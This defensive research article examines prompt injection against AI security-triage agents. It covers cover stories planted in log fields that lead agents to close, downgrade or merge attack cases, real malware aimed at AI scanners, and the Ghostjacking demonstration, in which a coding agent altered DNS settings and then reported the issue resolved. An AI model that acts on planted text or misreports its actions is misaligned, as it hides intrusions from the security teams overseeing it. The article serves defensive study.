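| Closed within eight tries | 56% | not tested |

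Because of a spending limit, Gemini 4 was tested on fewer cases, with only four tries, so the fair comparison is 37% for flash-lite against 17% for Gemini 4. Gemini 4 resisted better, but its four induced closures doubled the number of attack cases it closed. Flash-lite wrongly closed 19 of its 46 cases without being manipulated, and about 15 induced closures left only about 12 open.

The successful texts were cover stories. One was a program name that included a ticket number and suggested that the site reliability team had authorised a debugging session. Another made a command look like a routine health check. In a case of misused emergency access, the attacker mentioned scheduled maintenance in the written reason and claimed that the security team knew about it.

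A real attacker would rarely see the agent's verdicts, so assuming eight tries with feedback is generous to the attacker. But the first try needs no feedback, and it closed 22% of the remaining cases with flash-lite and 17% with Gemini 4. An attacker who can buy the same triage product could also practise on a private copy. Practising on the victim's system would be risky, because most attempts made the models classify the case as malicious (85% with flash-lite and 81% with Gemini 4). Canale notes that defenders can use such probing as a signal.

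Repeated tries also make it more likely that a case will be closed by chance. If any change to a field had a 10% chance of turning an open case into a closed one, eight independent changes would close 57% of the cases by chance alone. That is close to the 56% that Canale measured, and the test included no comparison with harmless filler text. Still, I don't think chance explains the whole effect.

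The background rate presumably covers changes in both directions, and flash-lite's first-try success rate was about twice as high. Gemini 4 closed no further cases after the first try, although chance alone should have produced a few more.

Another of Canale's tests suggests that the content of the stories matters. Canale replayed the attacker's 227 texts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained for triage on labelled alerts. It closed 28% of cases when no text was injected, 28% with the fixed instruction-like text, and 36–40% with the texts that the adaptive attacker had written for the Gemini models. After further training, the model showed a weaker and less consistent effect, closing 15%, 9% and 13–21% of cases under the same three conditions. Cover stories written for one model can therefore sometimes work on another.

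### Why "treat fields as data" does not stop a cover story

A common defence is to tell the model that log fields are data and that it must never follow instructions in them. Canale's prompt included this instruction in every test. The defence addresses direct orders, and it may have helped against the fixed text. But a model can follow it perfectly and still treat a cover story as true, because the story contains false information rather than instructions.

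The model also cannot simply ignore fields that an attacker can write to, because they often hold the best evidence. An engineer who uses emergency access to repair an outage has to give a reason too, and an honest reason may well mention maintenance or a ticket number.

The agent needs to check the story against a record that the attacker cannot write. If a program name cites a ticket, the agent can look up the ticket and check whether it covers that machine at that time. In Canale's test, the model's background information included whether a person was on call but no ticket records, so the model had to judge a ticket number by how plausible it looked.

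### Text that makes an agent overreact

Injected text can also push an agent to do too much. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four models respond to a simulated intrusion that began with a phishing email. The agents could search logs, read emails, isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts. Barnes counted an injection as successful when the agent took an action whose details, such as a domain name, came from the injected text.

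Obvious commands succeeded in 0–7% of cases, depending on the model. Text that fitted the context of the investigation succeeded in 15–25%, and more complicated text, such as instructions split into several steps or written in several languages, in 0–10%. As in the other tests, plausible text worked better than open commands, though the task and models were different.

The agents also took at least one wrong containment step in 45% to 82.5% of the simulated incidents. The results don't show that the injected text caused all of these errors, because every scenario contained such text and there is no comparison without it. Barnes also treats resistance to injection and restraint in acting as separate qualities. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took wrong containment steps least often, but contextual text fooled it more often than it fooled Gemini 3 or DeepSeek 3.2.

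An intruder could use needless containment as a distraction, or to disrupt the company directly. This limits how much a security team can protect itself by making its agent quicker to isolate machines.

### Attempts in real attacks

Attackers already write text aimed at AI security tools. Most known examples target programs that inspect files, code or emails rather than agents that close cases, but the mechanism is similar. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that an AI scanner typically places the suspect file directly after its own instructions.

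Some attackers write instructions for the AI to return a clean verdict. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* mentions malware from June 2025 containing an instruction for AI tools to report that they had found nothing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* describes a malicious software package that contained both a direct order and a claim that its code was legitimate and had passed internal tests. The security company Koi Security flagged the package anyway.

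Other attackers try to make the analysis fail. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a code comment meant to trigger a model's safety rules so that the model refuses to continue. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a group linked to Russia used this method against targets in Ukraine, and the comment contained a request for instructions to build a nuclear weapon. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* discusses spyware that opens with similar material and fake system instructions.

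Format imitation has appeared in real malware too. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes a program, linked to North Korea, that contained 38 fake system messages styled after an AI triage tool. The messages were about memory errors, expired credentials and repeated failures, apparently to make the tool abandon its analysis. An abandoned analysis could have the same result as a benign verdict if the surrounding software treats a missing answer as "nothing found".

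Phishers have also tried hiding long passages of harmless text in their emails, in type too small for people to see. These passages included a sportswear newsletter and an entire romance novel. The email security company Sublime Security found a few dozen such cases in one week. Its engineer Luke Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work".

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* covers a September 2026 Mandiant report that includes evidence from the firm's own investigations. In March, Mandiant responded to supply-chain attacks linked to a group known as UNC6780 or TeamPCP. The group's techniques included prompt injection against AI coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. The article does not report that any scanner gave a wrong verdict as a result.

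Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) comes closest to measuring how well real attempts work. In March 2026, the company found scripts on its platform with text meant to mislead its AI-based detection. It then added similar comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models on them. With as few as 20 comments, one of the weaker models detected 67% of the scripts instead of 90%. With more than 1,000 comments, some models treated the repetition as suspicious, and their detection rates recovered.

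Detection was lowest, at 53% across all models, when the comments made up less than 1% of the file. Cloudflare suggests that sparse comments influence the model without attracting attention. But comments make up a small share mainly in large files, and the models caught only 12–18% of files over three megabytes, whatever the comments said. File size may therefore explain some of the drop in detection.

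None of these reports describes a triage agent that closed a case about a real attack because of planted text, and no such closure appears to have been confirmed publicly. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Researchers found these samples because some other check caught them or because somebody went looking, so a sample that got past every check would be missing from the reports. A company whose agent had closed such a case would probably find out only after discovering the intrusion another way.

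## False closures and false resolution notes

When an agent accepts a cover story and enters its verdict in the case system, other software and people act on that entry. The closure removes the case from the queue and stops the processes that would have prompted someone to look at it again. The resolution note then gives anyone who does look at the case a reason to agree with the verdict.

### A login on the finance server

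This example is invented, but the case software behaves as vendors document. An intruder steals a contractor's password and logs in to a company's finance server at 2:10 on a Saturday morning. The server logs the account, the source address and the name of the connecting computer. The connecting computer supplies its own name, so the intruder has named it after a backup job and added a made-up number for a change ticket, the record in which a company approves planned work.

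A detection rule raises an alert because the contractor has never logged in at that hour or from that address, and the alert opens a high-severity case. The company allows its triage agent to close such cases. The agent finds no other activity from the address and takes the computer's name as a sign of planned maintenance. Four minutes after the login, it fills in six fields.

| Field | What the agent enters | What follows |
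|---|---|---|
| Status | Resolved | The case leaves the queue and its timers stop |
| Classification | Expected activity | Searches for confirmed attacks skip the case |
| Reason | Planned maintenance | Reports count the closure as routine |
| Note | The login belongs to approved backup work, and there is no other suspicious activity | A reviewer finds an explanation |
| Closing time | 2:14 | The response looks fast |
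| Owner | The triage agent | Colleagues assume that the case is taken care of |

Changing the status has the most immediate effect. Microsoft Defender's alert queue shows only new and in-progress alerts from the last seven days by default. Cortex XSOAR, a SOAR platform, likewise lists only open cases from the last seven days, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Management*. An analyst who starts work on Saturday morning would have to change the filter to see the login case.

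Closing a whole case can also hide alerts that the agent never considered. According to Microsoft, resolving a case in Defender also resolves every active alert linked to it. If an alert about a new administrator account on the finance server had been linked to the case at 2:13, the closure would have resolved that alert too.

Many teams use a timer to track the deadline for responding to a case. XSOAR stops these timers when a case closes, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Use SLA and Timer field commands manually in the CLI*. If the company pages a manager when a high-severity case passes its deadline, nobody gets a page about this login. A playbook that waits for a true positive before resetting the contractor's password never starts either. In *Anatomy of the change*, Kumar, Pena and colleagues (2026) advise Microsoft's customers to move such automation from single alerts to whole cases,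 which makes more of the response depend on one record's status.

A second system may appear to confirm the closure. Microsoft copies changes made in Defender to the same case in Sentinel, so an analyst who checks both will find matching records that come from the same decision.

The fields for time, reason and author also deserve some caution. According to BlinkOps, an automation company, an automation can set the closing time, close reason and notes in XSOAR. XSOAR's default reasons are "False Positive", "Resolved", "Duplicate" and "Other", according to Palo Alto Networks' *Customize incident close reasons*. Unless the customer adds its own reasons, "Resolved" could cover both approved work and an attack that somebody stopped. In D3 Security's *Close Incident*, a single command closes the case and can add a note. The sample note reads "This incident is finished and closed by Tom", but anyone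 who can run the command could type Tom's name. An investigator needs the case's change history to find out which account closed it.

### What brings a closed case back

On Sunday night the intruder returns and copies payroll files from the server. A different detection rule raises an alert. The software and its settings determine whether anyone connects this alert with Saturday's login.

According to Microsoft, Defender does not reopen resolved cases or automatically merge them with others, even when its correlation software identifies them as related. It also does not automatically merge cases that have different owners or classifications. Any one of three fields that the agent filled in on Saturday (status, owner and classification) can therefore keep the login separate from the payroll case that an analyst investigates on Monday. The analyst can change these fields and merge the cases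 by hand, a feature that Microsoft offers in preview, but only after noticing that they are related.

Microsoft's *Create a custom analytics rule from scratch*, an older set of instructions for Sentinel, describes a setting that lets whoever writes a detection rule choose whether a matching alert reopens a closed case or starts a new one. The setting covers only alerts from the same rule. Even with reopening switched on, the payroll alert would not reopen the login case, although another strange login might.

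Sources disagree about whether to reopen closed cases automatically when related alerts arrive. WA SOC's *Updating a Sentinel Analytic Rule Incident Grouping*, from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, recommends that customers always leave Sentinel's reopening option off, because it can put finished cases back in the queue and attach unrelated alerts to them. Google's *Configure alert grouping* recommends switching on a similar option in Google's own product to reduce duplicates. That product opens a new case by default, but with the option on, it reopens the old case when a new alert carries the same group number, assigned by the tool that raised the alerts. Neither source gives false closures as a reason.

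Both settings have a drawback when the closure was false. If the old case reopens, the analyst sees the login and the later payroll alert together, but also a note dismissing the login as harmless. A new case contains neither the note nor the login. Kumar and colleagues mention a tab in Defender that shows similar cases, which could help the analyst find the earlier login. Either way, the company can still catch the attack through the open payroll alert, and the attack is lost only if the agent closes that alert too.

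Closed cases sometimes reopen unexpectedly. In *The closed Tickets are reopened in Microsoft sentinel automatically*, Keste (2026) asked Microsoft's user forum why closed cases kept returning to "New" when a log entry listed an updated alert as the cause. A second tool can also raise the matter again. Elastic's *Microsoft Defender XDR Incident External Alerts* describes a rule that maintains one alert for each Defender case in Elastic, another SIEM. If an analyst closes the Elastic alert, a later update from Defender opens a new one, according to detection.fyi's copy of the rule, *Microsoft Defender XDR Incident External Alerts*. This helps only if the Defender case changes after the closure.

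Reopening a case may not correct the response time. In XSOAR, a stopped timer can only be reset to zero. Cyware, another maker of case software, excludes the time between closure and reopening. If the company discovered the intrusion after nine days and reopened the login case, the response time under Cyware's method would be the original four minutes plus the time spent on the case after reopening, even though the intruder had nine days on the network.

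The company may also run out of time to reopen the case. Administrators in Cyware can set a time limit after which nobody can reopen it. According to Kumar and colleagues, Defender keeps case data for 180 days unless the customer arranges longer storage, so if a company discovers an intrusion after seven months, the case about the intruder's first login may be gone.

### What the note adds

Defender shows the resolution note beside the closure in the case's activity log and again in a side panel. The note is probably one of the first things a reviewer reads, and it can make a wrong verdict more convincing. In Microsoft's phishing trial, described earlier, analysts missed malicious emails much more often after seeing the agent's plausible but wrong explanation.

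The note also changes who appears to be making the claim. The backup job appears in the login record only as part of a computer name that the intruder chose, but the company's own triage agent describes it in the note as "approved backup work". Unless the note includes the source of the claim, a reader has no reason to doubt it more than any other sentence in the case.

When someone closes a Cyware case that other cases have been merged into, the software also closes those cases and copies the closing note to them. A false explanation of one login can therefore end up on alerts that the agent never examined.

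### Notes that invent, omit or repeat

A note can be false because it contains invented evidence. In the finance example, the agent might write that it found the change ticket approved when it never opened the ticket system. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the note with a log of the agent's searches. Canale found no invented events in the simulation described earlier, but checked which events the models cited, not whether they had performed every check they mentioned.

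A note can also mislead by leaving something out. The agent could truthfully write that the account is valid and the password was correct, but omit the unfamiliar address and the unusual hour. Pandey and Bhujang showed that injected text can cause this kind of omission in summaries. Checking each sentence against the logs would find no error, so the reviewer has to read the evidence the note does not mention and repeat much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

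The hardest note to catch is one that accurately repeats a false claim. For example, an agent might write, "The connecting computer's name refers to a backup job and a change ticket, which is consistent with planned maintenance." The log contains that name, and the name refers to a ticket. If a reviewer or a program checks whether every statement in the note has a matching log entry, the note passes because the agent copied the log correctly. The check doesn't detect that the intruder wrote that part of the log.

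Somebody has to look up the ticket to catch the error, and careful wording would at least prompt the reviewer to do so. When an agent shortens its findings into a note, it can easily replace the true statement "The computer's name refers to a ticket", which shows where the information came from, with the false statement "The ticket covers this login".

### Ghostjacking

Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against misbehaving agents, has demonstrated a similar sequence with coding agents, which write software and change its configuration. It presented the technique, called Ghostjacking, at DEF CON in August 2026.

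In one version of the attack, the attacker sends a web request that Cloudflare's firewall will block and log. The request's user agent field contains text that looks like a security scanner's report of a fault in the company's DNS settings, which direct visitors and email to the right servers, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. When an analyst asks the agent to review the blocked requests, it "repairs" the fault by changing the settings to benefit the attacker. It then reports the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

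The firewall blocked all of these requests, but blocking them also delivered the attacker's text to the agent. The agent redirected the company's traffic and then gave a reassuring answer to the analyst who had asked for the review.

Tenet reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 model. If that means exactly ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. The figure covers the whole attack, so it does not show how often the agent gave a false report.

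In another version, one AI system passed the attacker's claim to the next. Sentry, a service that collects software error reports, has its own AI agent, Seer, to analyse them. Tenet used an exposed key to send Sentry a fake error report with a recommended fix. Seer included the fix in its analysis as its own finding. The coding agent Cursor relied on that finding and ran the attacker's program. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) describes Seer as "vouching" for the attacker. A resolution note could make an attacker's cover story credible in the same way, since the next reader sees the conclusion under the agent's name.

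A vendor ran these demonstrations in a laboratory, on coding agents rather than products that triage cases. The agents could change settings or run programs. One agent reported "resolved" to an analyst but did not enter that status in a case system. The attack text also proposed actions for the agent to take, whereas a cover story only has to make an attack look harmless. Ghostjacking therefore provides little evidence about how often a triage agent would falsely close a case, but it does show that an agent can act on text from a security log and then misreport the outcome.

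The number of exposed companies is also smaller than some coverage suggests. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare setup, including six in the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine writes that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but this seems to reflect how many use Cloudflare or Datadog, a monitoring service that Tenet also tested. A company is exposed only if it also connects the service to an agent that can act on what it reads.

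IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends giving agents that process logs and alerts read-only access. This restriction would have prevented the DNS change, and it would also prevent a triage agent from closing cases.

### When later cases rely on an old note

Suppose nobody discovers the intrusion, and a month later the intruder logs in again from a computer with the same name. If the agent can search past cases, it will find one with the same account, server and computer name, closed as approved backup work. That closure was based on the computer's name, so an agent that treats the name and the closure as two separate reasons to close the new case is counting the intruder's claim twice. Further closures made on the same basis would not add evidence either.

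Security teams have good reasons to consult old cases. Microsoft explains in an older post that an analyst's classifications help colleagues classify similar new alerts faster and help Microsoft improve its detections. One wrong classification probably has little effect on detections that serve many customers, but it could matter much more within a single company, which may have only a few earlier cases involving its finance server.

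Analysts can give Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent "lessons", which carry a past judgement into new cases more directly. An analyst has to choose to teach the agent, and can preview the lesson before saving it, so the agent's own verdicts do not become lessons automatically. Microsoft says the agent then treats the lesson as supporting evidence.

An attacker would therefore have to deceive a person as well. Suppose the agent correctly identifies a fake invoice as phishing, but an analyst believes the sender's story about a new billing company. The analyst changes the verdict to false positive and teaches the agent that invoices from that address are legitimate, which makes the agent more likely to accept the attacker's next invoice.

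Before saving a lesson, Microsoft's software checks that it is relevant and does not conflict with earlier feedback, but neither check establishes whether the lesson is true. Microsoft also advises analysts to name specific senders and subjects, but a false lesson about one billing address would fit that advice.

The conflict check can protect a false lesson that was saved first. If another analyst later recognises the fraud and tries to teach the agent the opposite, the software may report a conflict with the earlier feedback. The analyst then has to reword the correction or have the old lesson rejected, which only a Security Administrator can do. Once the lesson is rejected, the agent stops using it for future emails, but Microsoft does not describe any automatic review of emails the agent has already closed using that lesson.

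No published test appears to measure how much a false note or lesson changes a triage agent's later verdicts. The closest evidence is Tenet's demonstration, in which Cursor relied on Seer's finding, and Microsoft's trial, in which some analysts trusted a wrong explanation. An agent might well be less likely to accept an old note if it also had the original logs and instructions to check them. But the note may eventually be all that remains, because many companies keep cases longer than raw logs.

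When an agent is removed, Microsoft deletes the stored feedback but keeps the history of the cases the agent triaged, so an analyst or a replacement agent can still find an old false closure and rely on it.

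## Lowered severity and merging into harmless cases

An agent can hide an attack without labeling the case a false alarm. It can lower the case's severity, so that analysts open it late or never, or merge the case into a harmless one. Product documentation shows how each action could hide an attack, but no published test appears to measure how often an attacker can make a triage agent do either.

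### What severity controls

According to Microsoft, a case in Defender takes the severity of its most serious alert, and an analyst can change that severity by hand. Other parts of a company's response may depend on it.

Many case systems use severity to set deadlines. By default, Splunk SOAR allows one hour to close a high-severity case, 12 hours for a medium one and 24 hours for a low one, according to Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements*. The same limits apply to approvals. If a manager doesn't answer a playbook's request to approve a password reset, the request escalates after an hour in a high-severity case, but only after a day in a low-severity one.

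An example in Palo Alto Networks' *Create incident timers and SLAs* (2024) gives analysts 60 minutes to start work on a critical case and 120 minutes for a high-severity one. The timer stops when the status changes from new to under investigation, so a triage agent that changes the status would stop it before any person had looked at the case.

Severity can also determine whether anyone is paged at night. PagerDuty, a service that contacts on-call staff, gives alerts marked "critical" or "error" high urgency and escalates them if nobody responds. Alerts marked "warning" or "info" get low urgency and cannot escalate, according to PagerDuty's *Dynamic Notifications*.

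PagerDuty raises the urgency of an existing case when an alert becomes more severe but never lowers it. If the detection tool pages somebody first and the agent lowers the severity a few minutes later, the urgency stays high. But if the company sends alerts to the agent first and passes only the result to PagerDuty, a wrongly lowered severity can prevent the page. PagerDuty assigns high urgency to an alert with no severity, which is a sensible default in case an agent fails to answer.

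Severity can also determine whether emails are sent and automations run. Microsoft says Defender customers can choose to receive emails only about certain severities, such as medium and high alerts from the software that monitors employees' machines. In an example from Palo Alto Networks, an automation rule opens a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking program, when an issue is critical.

### How long a lowered case can wait

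Suppose the agent in the finance server example finds the backup story plausible but cannot confirm it. It lowers the severity from high to low at 2:14 on Saturday morning instead of closing the case. The company uses Splunk's default deadlines, which change with the severity and are counted from the creation of the case at 2:10.

| Severity | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 hour | Saturday, 3:10 |
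| Medium | 12 hours | Saturday, 14:10 |
| Low | 24 hours | Sunday, 2:10 |

The change gives the intruder up to 23 more hours. In the original example, the intruder copied the payroll files on Sunday night, so a team that met even the low-severity deadline would have looked at the login before the files were copied. An intruder who copied the files on Saturday afternoon could have finished before anyone opened the case.

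Teams also miss deadlines. Suppose the analysts can handle eight cases an hour and always take the most severe first. If seven high- and medium-severity cases arrive every hour, they have time for one low-severity case an hour, and a low-severity login case with 20 others ahead of it waits about 20 hours. If eight high- and medium-severity cases arrive every hour, nobody ever opens the login case. Canale's measure would not count the attack as lost, because the alert remains open.

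There is little direct evidence on how easily an attacker could cause such a change. Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini and found downgrade rates below 8% in every labelling condition. But the model only wrote a label and had no tools for changing a case. Much of the injected text also contained requests for a benign label, so the low rate is weak evidence about text written to make an attack look real but unimportant.

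Such text may succeed more easily than a cover story meant to close the case. The intruder has to make the finance server login look approved to get it closed, but making the connecting computer look like a test machine with no valuable data might be enough to lower the login's severity.

According to Microsoft, a change in severity can start an automation rule in Sentinel, so a customer could have a rule notify a person whenever the agent lowers a high-severity case.

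### How one case absorbs another

Case systems combine cases so that, for example, an analyst can investigate a phishing email once even if forty employees report it. Some products attach the duplicates to a main case, as "children" of a "parent". Others use correlation software, which looks for signs that cases belong together and moves their alerts into one case. Microsoft says Defender's correlation software checks for shared users, devices, files or email senders, events close together in time, and sequences that suggest an attack in several stages.

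ServiceNow's software for tracking IT problems and security cases links security incidents as parent and child. The table compares a Defender merge with this arrangement, as described in ServiceNow's *Parent and child security incident relationships* and *Playbook for Child Security Incident Automation*.

| | Defender merge | ServiceNow parent and child |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the absorbed case | Closes at once | Stays open until the parent closes |
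| Severity | The combined case should take the level of its most severe alert | Not among the details that the playbook copies to the parent |
| Alerts and evidence | All alerts move to the surviving case | The playbook copies affected users, machines and technical traces to the parent |
| History | Comments and log entries move only with a preview feature | The child remains a separate record and receives the parent's notes |
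| Closing the surviving or parent case | Resolves all its active alerts | Normally closes the active children too |

After a merge, the absorbed case is no longer available in the Defender portal, and links to it redirect to the surviving case. The closed original remains in Sentinel's older portal with its comments and history, which records the removal of its alerts. If the merge was automatic, the history lists the correlation software as the author.

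Analysts cannot choose which case survives a merge, even when they start it themselves. Merging can also change a case's name, so they cannot rely on the title to find the attack again. Microsoft warns customers who use titles in their automation rules about these name changes.

Defender does not automatically merge closed cases. This rule kept the login and payroll cases apart in the earlier example, and here it helps the security team because the correlation software cannot move an open attack case into a harmless case that somebody has already closed. The software could still merge the attack with an open harmless case, and an agent or analyst could then close the combined case.

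According to Microsoft, software with permission to manage security data can also merge Defender cases, adding a comment and reasons such as "same campaign" or "same actor". The software supplies these reasons itself, so a manipulated agent could give a false one. Microsoft describes its own triage agents as classifying and resolving alerts, not merging cases, so the risk applies mainly to agents that customers build or buy elsewhere and give this permission.

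A merge can cause further confusion if the company keeps its tickets in a separate system. Through Sentinel's API, an absorbed case appears as closed, with no alerts and a "redirected" label. Microsoft suggests adding a link to the surviving case and possibly raising the severity of that case's ticket. Otherwise, the attack's ticket might look closed and empty while its alerts sit under a ticket still marked low severity. Elastic tells analysts who investigate a Defender case to check whether it has been merged into another.

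In ServiceNow, the child keeps its own record, but closing the parent cancels the child's active response tasks, such as isolating a machine. If the child has no other open tasks, it closes too and receives the parent's closure information. ServiceNow's *Close security incidents* lists "False positive" among the available closing codes, so a case about a real attack could end up with that code because somebody applied it to the parent. ServiceNow does prevent a case from closing while it has unfinished post-incident reviews, which may give someone a chance to notice the mistake.

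ServiceNow's ordinary IT tickets give people more opportunity to object. Resolving a parent ticket also resolves its children and copies its notes to them, but closing the parent does not close them. According to ServiceNow's *Synchronization between a parent and a child incident*, a child ticket is closed either by the person who reported the problem or automatically under a separate setting. An employee whose laptop is still broken can therefore object, whereas a security alert from a detection rule has no human reporter who could do so.

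Merging can also spread a downgrade. An option in Splunk Mission Control makes child cases copy the parent's owner, status, urgency and disposition (its final classification). With that option on, an agent could lower the urgency of several cases by changing only the parent. PagerDuty instead gives a combined case the urgency of its most severe alert.

### One decision for several alerts

In the simulations described earlier, some attacks still had an open alert after triage because they had raised several and the agent did not close them all. Merging the alerts could remove this protection by putting them all under one decision. This is an inference from how the products work, not a measured result.

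Suppose an agent wrongly closes 40% of attack alerts, and an attack raises three alerts. If the mistakes are independent, the agent closes all three 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the alerts are merged into one case and the agent makes a single decision with the same error rate, it closes all three 40% of the time.

The real difference is probably smaller. Mistakes on related alerts are rarely independent, since the same cover story may appear in all of them. An agent that sees the three alerts together also has more evidence and may make fewer mistakes. Microsoft cites this as a benefit of correlation, since alerts that look harmless separately can reveal a multistage attack when viewed together.

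That benefit depends on combining alerts that belong together. Suppose 40 employees report a genuine newsletter, and one reports a phishing email that copies its design and subject line. If the agent merges the phishing report into the newsletter case, the other reports make the phishing email look less suspicious. An analyst who opens three of the 41 emails at random has about a 7% chance of seeing the phishing email.

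An attacker might also try to get the correlation software itself to make this mistake by reusing details from a harmless case. That would be hard to plan against Defender because Microsoft keeps the exact correlation criteria secret. An agent that merges cases after reading their text might be easier to influence.

### The attempt to relabel Datadog's issues

In February 2026, someone tried to make an AI triage workflow put the same label on everything in a queue. The queue held bug reports and feature requests, not security cases, for a public Datadog code repository. The workflow used Claude to read each new issue and assign it to a team.

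*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, is the company's own report of the incident. On 27 February, an account that claimed to be an autonomous AI agent opened two issues within 20 minutes. The first contained instructions for Claude to add a label to every open issue, whether or not it was a duplicate. The second contained instructions to edit the file that lists who is responsible for which code, and to assign the issue to a team named after the attacker. Claude identified both as attempts to manipulate it and did not follow the instructions.

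The attacker told the model to disregard particular instructions in its prompt, so they knew something about the workflow's defences. But both attempts were direct orders, which newer models often resist, so the two refusals don't show how the workflow would handle a better attempt. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6, and 40.7% against the older Sonnet 4.5.

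Earlier that morning, the same attacker had exploited an ordinary software flaw in another Datadog repository. The attacker hid a command in a file name to run code there and added a harmless change on a separate branch. Other restrictions kept the attacker from reaching the main code or critical secrets.

Hamsen and colleagues recommend giving the model very little control over labels. In their sample workflow, the model reads the title of one proposed code change and writes a category to a file. A separate program checks that the category is one of three permitted values and applies the label. A manipulated model could still choose the wrong category for that change, but it could not relabel any others. A security team could limit an agent's control over severity in the same way.

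### Closing, lowering and merging compared

The three actions differ in how easily an analyst can undo them, what remains visible and how long they can delay the response. The times in the table use Splunk's default deadlines, and the other entries follow from the product behaviour described above.

| Action | How to undo it | What analysts can still see | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the case | Reopen it, if the software still allows this | The case leaves the default queue but appears in searches for closed cases | Until a later alert or an audit leads someone back to it |
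| Lowering its severity | Raise the severity again | The case stays open, further down the queue | 11 more hours for high to medium, 23 for high to low, and longer if the team misses its deadlines |
| Merging it (in Defender) | Move its alerts to a separate case by hand | The alerts stay open under another case, but the original leaves the portal | None if someone promptly investigates the combined case, or as long as a closure if someone closes it |

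A lowered severity is the easiest change to undo, but correcting the field does not recover the lost hours. A merge is harder to undo because an analyst has to work out which alerts came from which case. In ServiceNow, the analyst may also have to restart response tasks that were cancelled when the parent was closed.

Closing an incident probably helps an attacker most, since it can hide an attack indefinitely in one step, but it is also the action a security team is most likely to check. A team that reinvestigates only a sample of false-positive closures would miss every case that the agent had downgraded but left open. It would find an attack merged into a harmless case only if the sample included that case and the reviewer looked at all of its alerts.

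An agent that can change severity could also get around a rule that requires a person to close high-severity cases. If the agent is allowed to close low-severity cases itself, it can lower the severity of a case and then close it without asking anyone. To prevent this, the company could base the agent's right to close a case on the severity that the detection tool originally assigned.

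## How induced closures differ from honest mistakes

An induced closure and an honest mistake leave the same kind of record, with an authorised identity, a permitted action and a plausible note. Asking the agent for its reasons is not a reliable way to tell them apart, because a manipulated model can invent a justification afterwards (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *AttriGuard*).

Investigators therefore have to look beyond the record. An attacker chooses which case to hide, relies on text in the evidence, may need several tries, and often has to hide more than one step of an intrusion. This can leave traces, but honest mistakes sometimes leave the same ones, and an attacker who succeeds on the first try leaves few.

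### The choice of case

An agent can make an honest mistake on any alert it finds difficult, while an attacker wants a particular case closed. If an agent escalates a dozen trivial scans but closes the alerts for a login and for the new administrator account and large download that followed, someone may have manipulated it.

A wrong closure that helped the intruder is less useful as a sign of manipulation than it sounds, because investigators often start from a known intrusion and work back through the closed cases about it. Every wrong closure they find helped the intruder, whether or not the intruder caused it. They therefore need to know how often the agent wrongly closes similar alerts when nobody has planted any text. If it normally wrongly closes 40% of them, two wrong closures out of five are to be expected.

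An attacker can also choose only among cases where planted text can reach the agent. In a more protected version of the simulated company, the model's verdict decided whether analysts would see 25 of the detected attacks. By Canale's count, only eight of these had an alert with a field that an attacker could write to. If the agent had closed one of the other 17, planted text would have been an unlikely explanation, although an agent that searches the logs might have found such text elsewhere. Checking for writable fields is therefore more useful for ruling out manipulation than for confirming it.

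Comparing alerts from the same attack can also help identify induced closures. Canale's attacker targeted alerts from seven of those eight attacks and twice got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert. Both times, another alert from the same attack stayed open because the attacker could not write to it. If an agent closed the alerts containing the intruder's text and escalated the ones without it, an investigator has reason to suspect the text. This pattern is not proof, because an alert about a command line differs in other ways from an alert about network traffic.

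If an attacker plants the same story everywhere, for example with a tool that adds it to every web request, the pattern of wrong closures doesn't reveal which alerts the attacker wanted closed. The agent wrongly closes whichever alerts it finds easiest to dismiss, and it probably closes many of the same ones through honest mistakes.

### Traces of failed attempts

An attacker who tries several excuses may leave a series of similar alerts with different wording. The same command might appear first with a mention of maintenance, then a health check, and finally an approved ticket. Most of the failed attempts in Canale's test led the model to classify the case as malicious, so an investigator should look for failed attempts among cases escalated in the hours before the closure, as well as among closed cases.

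This trail is often missing, because all four closures induced with Gemini 4 and about six of the roughly 15 induced with flash-lite happened on the first try.

An attacker can also make the failed attempts on a different model, since cover stories written for one model sometimes work on another. In Canale's test of borrowed stories, the small model trained for triage closed 11 of 34 attack cases under at least one of the stories, compared with 5 without any planted text. A real attacker would not know in advance which story would work, so the figure of 11 overstates an attacker's likely success.

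Harmless activity can also look like retrying. A vulnerability scanner sends thousands of slightly different requests, and an engineer whose request for emergency access was too vague may resubmit it with a fuller reason. Varied wording is more suspicious when the action stays the same and the explanations contradict each other.

### Mistakes around one intrusion

Several wrong closures involving the same machine would be strong evidence of manipulation if honest mistakes were independent. If an agent made 20 independent honest mistakes in a week, each equally likely to involve any of 1,000 machines, the chance of three or more involving the same machine would be about 0.1%.

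Honest mistakes are not independent, though. When Tsegai and colleagues tested Chain-of-Verification, all 158 attack alerts it dismissed belonged to one intrusion. An agent that misreads one scan will probably misread many others like it.

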